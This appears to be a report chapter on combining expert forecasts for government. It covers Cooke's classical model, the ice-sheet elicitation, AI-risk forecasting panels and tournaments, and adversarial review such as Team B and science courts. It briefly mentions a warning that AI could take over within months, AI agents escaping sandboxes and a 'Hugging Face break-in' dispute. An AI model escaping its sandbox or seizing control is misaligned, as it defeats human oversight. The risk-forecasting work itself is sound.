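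Nobody has found a formula for combining forecasts that reliably outperforms the others. *Report NEP-FOR-2026-07-13* (Hyndman, 2026) lists a new study of 516 aggregation algorithms by Christian König-Kersting and colleagues that, according to its title, "challenges the predictability" of how well such methods work. There is better evidence for selecting whose forecasts to include. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest against ten professional human forecasters, in which a score of zero means equal skill. A team of the ten best AI forecasting programs scored −0.26 points a question, while a team of all 274 programs scored −12.08.

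### Testing the experts first

In the 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft in the Netherlands, developed the "classical model". It is the best-known form of structured expert judgement, a fixed procedure for eliciting experts' probabilities and combining them. Cooke treats each expert as a hypothesis to test, as a statistician would test a claim about a drug.

The experts first answer seed questions, whose true answers the organisers know or will soon know. For each question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These numbers mark off four bands, and if the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, from lowest to highest.

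The calibration score compares the shares that actually landed in each band (s) with those expected shares (p), over N seed questions:

D = sum over the four bands of s × ln(s ÷ p)

calibration = chance that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2 × N × D

The score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It ranges from 0 to 1, and higher scores are better.

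An expert could earn a high score by giving enormous ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. For each question the organisers set an overall range that is slightly wider than all the experts' answers and the truth. If r is the fraction of that range that each band takes up, then:

information = sum over the four bands of p × ln(p ÷ r), averaged over the questions

An expert's weight is proportional to calibration × information, and it drops to zero if calibration is below a cut-off.

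In an imaginary example, three experts answer 20 seed questions, all on a scale from 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert gives the same range and a median of 50 for every question. Anna's range is 30 to 70, Ben's is 40 to 60 and Clara's is 45 to 55. The cut-off is 0.01.

| | True answers in each band | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 8, 9, 2 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 94% |
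| Ben | 3, 7, 6, 4 | 0.026 | 1.15 | 0.029 | 6% |
| Clara | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 1.76 | 0.0002 | 0 |

Clara gave the most precise answers, but half of the true values fell outside her ranges when only a tenth should have, so her estimates get no weight. Ben's ranges were also too narrow, and his extra precision can't make up for that. Calibration usually dominates the weighting because calibration scores can vary by factors of millions between experts, while information scores seldom vary by more than a factor of about three.

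If Anna gives the disaster a probability of 0.1% and Ben gives it 20%, the weighted average is 1.3%. If they swap estimates, it is 18.8%. The model can therefore produce a much more decisive answer than the plain average of 10%, but only because the experts' answers to the seed questions determined how much weight each of them gets.

The level of the cut-off is arbitrary, but Cooke proved that with a cut-off above zero, experts who want the most weight can do no better in the long run than to state what they really think. Without one, an expert could gain by pretending to be more certain than they are.

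### Do the weights beat a plain average?

In most applications, the answers that matter arrive decades later or never, so researchers use cross-validation to test whether weighting experts produces better forecasts than counting them equally. They split the seed questions into two sets, calculate the weights from one, and score the combined forecast on the other.

Abigail Colson and Cooke did this in 2017 for 33 professional studies, using 80% of the seed questions in each to set the weights. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would happen about once in a thousand tries.

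On the questions held back, the weighted combinations scored higher overall than the equal-weight ones, although their calibration score was only about three quarters as high. They were about twice as informative, and the test multiplied calibration by informativeness. That overall score is a fair measure for somebody who needs a usable range, but a more doubtful one for a government worried about disasters, which may care much more about whether the truth falls outside the range than about how narrow the range is.

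Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, had already raised a sharper objection in 2008. He left out one seed question at a time and found that performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in five. Cooke replied that this test was biased against performance weights. The later, larger set of studies favours Cooke, but he invented the method and co-wrote the analysis, so an independent test would be useful.

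Neither kind of test addresses the most important objection for AI, which is that seed questions may test the wrong skill. A glaciologist who gives well-calibrated ranges for last year's snowfall has shown that they know how uncertain they are about familiar measurements. Applying that result to their forecasts about an ice sheet in 2100 assumes that the skill carries over.

### Asking 22 people about the ice sheets

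Structured expert judgement can put a number on a process such as rapid ice flow, which the 2007 IPCC report left out of its main range of sea-level rise. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) used it with 22 specialists in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*. Michael Oppenheimer had been one of the sharpest critics of the omission, and Cooke was also an author.

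The team held a two-day workshop in Washington in January 2018 and an identical one near London in February. The experts discussed the questions together but answered privately. They answered 16 seed questions. A seed question in an earlier study, for example, was how much ice Iceland's nine main ice caps had gained or lost in one year. The main questions were about snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea, separately for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, with 2°C or 5°C of warming by 2100. On the second day the experts saw the provisional results and could revise their answers, but few did.

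The experts also had to say how the processes were linked, such as how likely melting was to be in the top 5% of their range if Greenland's ice flow was. Experts who think one extreme makes another more likely see much more danger than their separate ranges suggest. Accounting for these links raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

Eight experts passed the cut-off of 0.01, six of them from the American workshop. A cut-off of 0.399 would have given the best score but left only two experts. Bamber and colleagues chose the lower one so that both workshops would be represented, and the score was almost as good. This was sensible, but the choice was about legitimacy as much as accuracy, since a finance minister might accept an estimate from eight glaciologists that she would refuse from two.

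With 5°C of warming, the combined median for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 was 51 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 178 centimetres. The IPCC's 2013 report had given a likely range of 6 to 35 centimetres for a roughly comparable case. With the expansion of warming seawater and melt from mountain glaciers included, the median total rise was 1.1 metres, with a 5% chance of more than 2.4 metres.

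Weighting can change such results a lot. In a trial run that used nine experts from an earlier study and assumed 3°C of warming, the average contribution was 61.5 centimetres with equal weights and 33.5 centimetres with performance weights. That difference was far larger than the effect of the links between processes.

The method analysts use to turn three percentiles into a full probability curve also affects the result, especially at the extremes. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* found that estimates for Antarctica "hinge considerably" on that step. Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal had questioned how an earlier ice-sheet study combined its experts' uncertainties, and *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* (Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke, 2016) defended it. Averaging the end points of experts' ranges is an easily avoidable mistake.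 If one expert's range is 0 to 20 centimetres and another's is 80 to 100, this gives 40 to 60, which both experts consider nearly impossible. Bamber and colleagues averaged the probabilities instead, which would show the disagreement as two separate humps.

The elicitation then entered policy through the IPCC, whose 2021 report used these experts' judgements, together with a model of collapsing ice cliffs, for its low-confidence projections. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* gives the 83rd percentile of those projections for 2100 as 1.61 metres with very high emissions. The American government's coastal scenarios also drew on the IPCC. The judgements of 22 people, or really eight, have therefore helped set numbers that planners now use for roads and sewage works.

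### The tournament of 2022

No one has published a comparable exercise for AI with seed questions and weights. The closest is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments who are usually not specialists in the subject (*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*).

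Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up of either superforecasters or experts. The organisers later merged the teams so that the two groups had to debate each other before each person forecast again. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the process, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The organisers paid for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon. On distant questions, they paid participants for predicting what others would say, because participants could not wait until 2100 to be paid.

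Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, describes minimal convergence between experts and superforecasters after they argued. It gives the median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 as 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The arithmetic mean of those two figures is 1.7% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.1%, so the averaging rule would matter less here than which group an official decided to trust.

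#### How the short-range questions turned out

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on four tests of AI:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
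| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. On the olympiad, the experts gave the actual outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four rows gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, which would be close to decisive if the rows were independent. But all four reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, so the strength of the evidence is much closer to that of a single row than to the product.

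Specialists did not consistently forecast better on the other resolved questions. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall. Both groups expected too much of green technology, and the experts' forecasts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $3.50 among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million.

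Perhaps specialists expect more change in their own fields. Their forecasts would then look good when a technology takes off and bad when it stalls, even if they had no special insight into which would happen. Two green technologies and one boom in AI are too few cases to prove this, but an official who gave the experts more weight because of the olympiad alone might be mistaking enthusiasm for insight.

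The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's forecast, much as the Covid-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble was more accurate than most of its members. But the median was no more accurate than a simple program that extended the current trend.

### What the panel now says

The Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with LEAP, which surveys the same broad groups every month for three years. Unlike a single tournament, a monthly panel can show how opinion changes. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the second wave included 277 experts (including 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 people from policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

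Forecasts of AI progress have been rising, but progress has still been faster than forecast. The survey's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about a measure from the evaluation group METR. METR times human experts on software tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI system completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In less than three weeks, the record had risen by more than four fifths of the increase the median expert had forecast for eight months.

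The panel's longer forecasts have become outdated just as quickly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems. A 60% forecast isn't wrong when the event happens, but the experts had plainly placed much of their probability on years after 2026.

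In the same eighth wave, the median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost of the human. If AGI does arrive, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The superforecasters, who expected slower progress than the experts did in 2022, now expect AGI slightly earlier.

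In the ninth wave, experts estimated the risk of a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates under a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

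| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The two columns are more useful than a single "probability of doom" because they separate a capability claim from a judgement about danger. A legislator can see that the median expert would raise their estimate of the risk for this century fivefold on learning that capabilities had grown quickly. We will know by 2030 whether the capability claim is true.

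The newest published wave, which closed on 7 July, asked about benefits under the same scenarios. The median expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years after rapid progress and 85 after slow progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Forecasting an extra decade of life is consistent with forecasting a 10% chance of an enormous catastrophe. A government that commissioned only the ninth wave, or only the tenth, would get a very one-sided picture even if the experts answered honestly.

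Medians also don't show how far the panel is split. About half of the variation in its pooled forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. A minister who saw one smooth curve would mistake all of that variation for uncertainty that every expert shares.

### The revision of November 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project forecasts with a small team and an explicit model instead of a large panel. On 10 November 2026 it moved its dates sharply forward.

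The main milestone in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest of the team, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Everyone on the team now expects it in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

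The biggest single reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks on it, with access to internal data and staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been gaining on a combined set of tests at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR then guessed, and used the word "guess", that AI itself now accounts for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. From those two numbers comes the one that alarmed the forecasters:

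speed-up due to AI = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.7

Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues say that the model was wrong and that they don't yet know why.

The calculation is quite sensitive to its inputs. If AI accounts for 40% of the extra speed, the answer is 1.4. METR also recalculated the 1.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were and got values from 1.1 to 2.9, which would put the AI speed-up between 1.1 and 2.5. The public version of the report leaves out the support for one important step, that growth in computing power can't explain the change, so outsiders can't check the strongest piece of evidence. None of this makes the revision unreasonable. Several of the team's simpler methods, which extend recent trends in different ways, also give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

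Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collects their reactions, including Paul Christiano's warning that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and notes that many sceptics remain. Most who revised their dates were responding to the same METR report, so their revisions count as little more than one new piece of evidence.

The team's and the panel's forecasts are now very far apart. Taken at face value, the panel's medians put the chance of AGI this century at 80%, with a quarter of that probability falling before 2039, so its typical expert gives AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance of something at least as capable by the end of 2027. The panel answered before METR's report, and some of its members have surely changed their estimates since. A midpoint between the two forecasts would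 fall in the 2030s, a date neither group has reason to believe. A fair summary for a legislature is that one group of serious forecasters expects the decisive change within about a year, another expected it in a generation, and there will be a good deal of evidence about which was right in the next 12 months.

### Who was wrong, and what it proves

Superforecasters have the worst record on AI progress, and the evidence goes beyond the 2022 tournament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin, and they did so again in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had already improved. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened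 and distrust dramatic change, which works well for elections and wars but worked poorly for AI test scores.

Kokotajlo's group has both overestimated and underestimated the speed of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the group's 2025 scenario, "AI 2027," had predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. In August the team reported that its dates had hardly changed (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Three months later it concluded that progress was ahead of the scenario. Publishing one's own errors is rare and admirable, but the errors are a reason not to write any one of the team's dates into law.

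Nearly everyone underestimated AI at some point, and the people most alarmed about it underestimated it least. But the tournament's data don't support concluding that they are also right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and the participants were all fairly good forecasters, which makes any real link hard to detect. But there is good reason to expect a weak link, because forecasting extinction also means forecasting how people will react, which is a different skill. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed the sketch of the years to 2026 that made Kokotajlo well known and found that the technical forecasts had held up,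 while most of those about politics and culture had not.

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms, which found that crowds were generally well calibrated but systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

#### Why nobody can score the extinction forecasts

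Waiting won't settle how much weight each expert should get. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to correct the weight given to the sceptics, and until then each year without it is only very slight evidence against the pessimists.

Suppose an official thinks in 2022 that the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are equally likely to be the right figure, and that the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100. By the end of 2030, eight years of survival would lower her confidence in the experts' figure from 50% to 49.93%. If the danger is concentrated after some future breakthrough, as most worried experts believe, surviving the early years would change her confidence even less.

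Organisers have two ways around this, both with drawbacks. They can reward people for predicting what other forecasters will say, as the tournament did. This gives participants a reason to report the state of opinion honestly, but it doesn't help if the whole crowd is mistaken. Or they can ask about nearer events for which the rival theories make different predictions. The tournament has one such question for 2030, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and experts 9%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends many more questions with horizons of 6 to 24 months, scored separately for each type of forecaster. These would in effect be seed questions for AI, and 20 of them would be enough to run Cooke's model.

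AI systems may soon do much of this work. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard of catastrophic risks, described in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), pools the answers of several leading models. Such forecasts are cheap and take minutes, which would suit a legislature well. But nobody knows how quickly the models' accuracy falls as questions become more unusual, and their forecasts of extinction can't be scored any more than people's can. It is also uncomfortable to ask AI systems about the dangers they may themselves pose.

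### Has any government used such a number?

Authorities have used Cooke's model in fields outside AI. In the 1990s, the European authorities in Brussels used it to quantify the uncertainty in computer codes that estimate the consequences of a nuclear accident. Before accepting it, they had two teams recruit different experts and follow the same protocol, and the results largely agreed. On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, scientists used it to assess volcanic risks more than seventy times over 14 years, and the authorities drew on the assessments when they decided which areas people had to stay out of. That is probably the closest any government has come to running its daily affairs by structured expert judgement, and it was helped by the volcano's continued activity, which let scientists check their estimates against what happened.

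No government appears to have publicly based a decision about AI on a pooled probability, though officials have seen such numbers. Kokotajlo gave his to a Senate subcommittee, and the International AI Safety Report drew on the Forecasting Research Institute's work. Within ten days of the November revision, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported the shortened forecasts in *Defense One*, a news site with many readers in the American military. The British government has run an internal forecasting tournament for its analysts, Cosmic Bazaar, since 2020. Its forecasts are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether any concerned AI or changed anything.

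LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as such a restriction, because the models had already been released. The panel's forecasts can't have had much influence on the decision, since the institute had barely finished collecting them.

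A pooled probability is easiest to use where a government has already said how much risk it will accept. The Netherlands aims by law to keep the yearly chance of dying in a flood below 1 in 100,000 for each person behind the dikes, so an engineer can use a probability of high water to judge whether the dikes are strong enough. A minister who hears that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3% has no such limit to compare it with.

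## Adversarial review: red teams, science courts and joint work by opponents

Adversarial review tests the reasons behind experts' probabilities, which pooling those probabilities does not do. Governments and scientists have tried it in three forms. In a red team exercise, outsiders attack an official assessment, and the officials who requested it decide what to make of the criticism and how much to publish. In a science court, advocates argue about facts in public before scientists with no stake in the dispute, who publish their findings. In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents design a test and publish the results together. An arbiter settles quarrels along the way but does not declare a winner.

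Red teams are easier to set up than science courts or joint work by opponents, because only one side has to want one. Baroness Hallett recommended them for Britain's emergency planning. American officials set up two of the best-documented red teams nearly fifty years apart, and both went wrong in similar ways.

### Team B and the Soviet missiles

Each year the CIA and other agencies wrote a National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces for the president. By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought these estimates understated Soviet progress. It asked President Ford for a "competitive analysis", in which outsiders would study the same classified data to see whether it supported different conclusions. William Colby, the CIA's director, put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

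Bush's exercise had three outside teams, although people usually speak of a single Team B. One team studied Soviet low-altitude air defences, another studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third, led by the Harvard historian of Russia Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. Members of the board that had asked for the review helped pick the participants.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the exercise in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). It thought the two technical teams had contributed constructively, with real give-and-take between the outsiders and the agencies' analysts. It was much harsher about the Pipes team, which in its view represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion", so the choice of members had predetermined the outcome. The team spent much of its effort attacking estimates from earlier years, although the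 board and Bush had agreed it would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. The agencies sent fairly junior specialists to debate the team, and someone then leaked a garbled, one-sided account to the press.

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the selection. He wrote that the board wanted to know why past estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to choose people who disagreed with them. He had a point, since a red team is supposed to attack and doesn't have to be balanced. But the review was still flawed, because the people defending the estimates were outmatched and nobody independent decided which attacks had succeeded.

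Another senator, Malcolm Wallop, complained that his colleagues had refused to say whose estimates were correct. He argued that nobody can rate the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate. The senators could hardly have determined in 1978 which estimates were accurate, but much of the answer is now known.

The Pipes team expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. The team found no evidence that the Soviets could detect submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might have deployed a system that could, and none has come to light. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet military spending had grown by only about 2% a year since 1976, about half its earlier estimate. Even the team on missiles, which the senators praised, had argued for higher estimates of accuracy, and in 1985 the CIA decided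 that it had overrated one of the main Soviet missiles.

The board's complaint about the past was better founded, because in the 1960s the agencies had repeatedly expected the Soviets to build fewer missiles than they did. Team B seems to have assumed that the next mistake would be of the same kind. But the CIA later reviewed its estimates from 1974 to 1986 and found that they had generally exaggerated how fast the Soviets would modernise their forces, which meant Team B had pushed the agencies further towards an error they were already making.

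The team was partly right about Soviet thinking. The Soviet military did plan to fight a nuclear war if one came. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a declassified CIA comment, accepts that analysts had put too little effort into understanding the motives behind Soviet policy, but calls the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic". American researchers who interviewed former Soviet officers and officials after the Cold War concluded that Washington had tended to overestimate Soviet aggressiveness and underestimate how much the Soviet leadership feared nuclear war.

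Team B persuaded many decision-makers even though it was very wrong about things that people could later count. Moynihan observed in early 1978 that its view of Soviet intentions had gone "from heresy to respectability" in about a year. Several members later served under President Reagan, who greatly increased military spending. The team still has admirers. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints extracts and argues that American analysts still make some of the mistakes the team described.

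### Five critics of climate science

In 2017 the physicist Steven Koonin proposed a red team for climate science. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency liked the idea, but the White House dropped it. In 2025 Chris Wright, President Trump's energy secretary, revived something like it and made Koonin one of five authors. The others were the climatologist Roy Spencer, the economist Ross McKitrick, and John Christy and Judith Curry, who had both criticised the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for years.

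Wright said he chose the five for their rigour and honesty and did not control their conclusions. The Environmental Defense Fund (2025), which sued over the group, complained that the group did not have "a single member" who agreed with the scientific consensus. The five wrote their report in about two months, without public meetings.

The Energy Department released the report on 29 July 2025. The EPA proposed the same day to rescind its 2009 endangerment finding that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, according to Energy Central's *DOE's climate warming FACA fiasco*. Federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars depended on that finding, and the EPA cited the new report against it.

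The five authors accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet. They argued that many models exaggerate the warming, that American records show no long-term increase in most kinds of extreme weather, and that warming will do less economic damage than people commonly believe. They also thought that the effect of American emission cuts on the climate would be too small to detect.

Unlike Team B's sponsors, Wright published the report as a draft and invited comments, which let critics answer it in five weeks. The climate scientists Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp organised more than 85 experts, who submitted over 400 pages on 2 September. They accused the five of picking convenient evidence and misrepresenting the studies they cited. Zeke Hausfather, for example, recognised a chart from his test of 17 old climate projections. The five had used it to argue that modellers overestimated the build-up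 of carbon dioxide, but had left out his main result, that most of the projections got the warming right.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, began their own assessment in August and paid for it themselves. On 17 September they concluded that the EPA's 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger. By then Wright had dissolved his group, which had not yet answered the comments.

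The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which, as S&P Global explains, requires government committees to have balanced viewpoints and hold public meetings. The government relied on an exception for groups that only exchange facts or information. Judge William Young rejected that argument in September, according to Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025). In December the government stopped contesting the claim, and Young ordered it to hand over the group's records, as Clark (2025) reported in *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*.

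On 30 January 2026 Young ruled that the group had broken the law. According to New York Times reporter Friedman, the department did not dispute that the group had met without the public and lacked a balanced membership. But the plaintiffs won little beyond the records and the declaration. According to the Climate Litigation Database, Young was satisfied that disclosure had repaired the harm, and he dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that it had violated the Act.

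Two weeks later the EPA repealed the endangerment finding anyway. It said it was not relying on the working group's report, and based the repeal on the legal argument that Congress had never authorised it to regulate car emissions because of global warming. Opponents promptly sued over that too. The scientists had got the government to stop relying on a weak piece of evidence, but the decision stayed the same, which suggests that the government had not needed that evidence.

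### A court for facts

Nine years before Team B, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a remedy for one-sided advice. He wanted to improve what he called mixed decisions, which combine science with morals and politics and which governments must often make before scientists agree. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) describes his three rules: separate the scientific questions from the others, keep the judges separate from the advocates, and publish the results. Kantrowitz distrusted ordinary advisory committees because their members often arrive with their minds made up. In 1975 he added cross-examination to his proposal.

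A task force under President Ford, with Kantrowitz in the chair, turned this into a detailed procedure in 1976:

1. The court invites interested groups to put forward a case and selects an advocate for each side, much as an agency selects contractors.
2. Each side lists the factual claims it relies on. Any claim that the other side accepts goes on an agreed list.
3. The advocates cross-examine each other about the remaining claims. The judges are scientists, preferably from neighbouring fields, who are less likely to have taken sides.
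4. The judges publish the agreed claims, their findings on the disputed ones, and the questions that nobody has enough evidence to answer. They recommend no policy.

A journalist called this a "science court", a name Kantrowitz never liked, and critics soon warned of a supreme court of science whose rulings younger scientists would not dare question. Still, about 250 people came to discuss it at Leesburg, Virginia, that September, and by January 1977 the leaders of the main scientific societies had endorsed a trial. Jimmy Carter then replaced Ford, and Mazur (1993) recalls in *The Science Court* that the new administration was not hostile but had other priorities, and the plans faded. An attempt to use the procedure in a dispute over a power line in Minnesota also failed.

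Many critics doubted that a science court could separate facts from values. The physicist Barry Casper pointed out that the choice of which questions the court will hear usually depends on political judgements. He also thought that facts become important only in combination with considerations the court would exclude. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin doubted that anyone could find impartial judges. Others objected that a contest between advocates trying to win is an odd way to look for the truth.

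Allan Mazur, a sociologist who had helped draft the 1976 proposal, thought small trials had answered the objection about values. In one, he refereed a dispute in New York State over whether the electromagnetic fields around high-voltage lines are hazardous. The main scientists on each side had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreement directly. Two scientists who warned of a hazard gave Mazur a list of factual claims, which their opponents called vague and untestable. The two revised the list, and their opponents generally found the new version much better. Mazur stopped there because it was already clear that the two sides could isolate the facts in dispute.

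Mazur had good evidence that opponents can agree on clear factual questions once somebody has chosen the subject, but Casper's objection was about the choice of subject. One science court might rule correctly on whether AI agents can escape from a well-built sandbox, and another on whether hiring software discriminates. Each ruling would draw a legislature's attention to a different danger.

Mazur suggested dropping the judges. In each trial the opponents disagreed about less than they had thought, and nobody could settle the few remaining claims with the data available, so judges would have had to report that they didn't know. He suggested keeping the two lists, of agreed and disputed facts, with a referee to help the two sides write them.

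These trials took place in universities, where no licence or construction project depended on the result, so they are weak evidence about how a science court would work in government. Kantrowitz ran one at Dartmouth College on the missile shield that Ashton Carter had assessed for Congress. The Federation of American Scientists later organised a science court on global warming for the World Bank, and one participant was "much discouraged" by its litigious nature, according to The Scientist's *Science Court*. Mazur, one of the procedure's inventors, ended up recommending it only for universities.

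His two lists would still suit the dispute between Daniel Kokotajlo and Yann LeCun over the Hugging Face break-in. A referee could make both men restate their positions as claims about specific instructions and log entries.

### Opponents who design the test together

Scientists usually argue in print, through a critique, a reply and a rejoinder. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who won the Nobel Prize in economics, thought opponents should run an experiment together instead. According to the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania, each side first describes the other's position in a way the other accepts as fair. The two sides then design a test that both consider fair and that could change their minds, and they publish the results jointly whoever wins.

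Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) proposed a fuller protocol in *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects?* An arbiter trusted by both sides settles disputes and keeps the data. The opponents record in advance which results would change their minds, at least to some extent. They accept that the first experiment may be inconclusive, and each side may propose another. They agree beforehand to publish, and the arbiter can go ahead if a participant withdraws.

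The extra experiment is there because people become inventive when they dislike a result. In a 2022 lecture, *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman recalled a series of experiments with a colleague whose theory differed from his. She would agree in advance that a certain result would contradict her theory, but when that result came out, as he had predicted, she would think of an explanation that had not occurred to her before.

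Barbara Mellers and her colleagues tried out the protocol, with Mellers as arbiter, on a dispute about a famous question. Researchers describe a woman called Linda, who studied philosophy and cares about social justice, and ask how likely various statements about her are. Many people think "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" is more likely than "Linda is a bank teller", which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig believed this "conjunction effect" came partly from the ambiguity of the word "and", and he proposed clearer wordings. Kahneman expected one of these wordings to make no difference.

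Another proposed way to remove the effect was to ask how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. This did not work by itself under any wording, but the effect disappeared with Hertwig's wordings once the researchers took unrelated statements off the list. Hertwig and Kahneman still interpreted the findings differently, but readers had one set of data that both men accepted and could see exactly where they disagreed.

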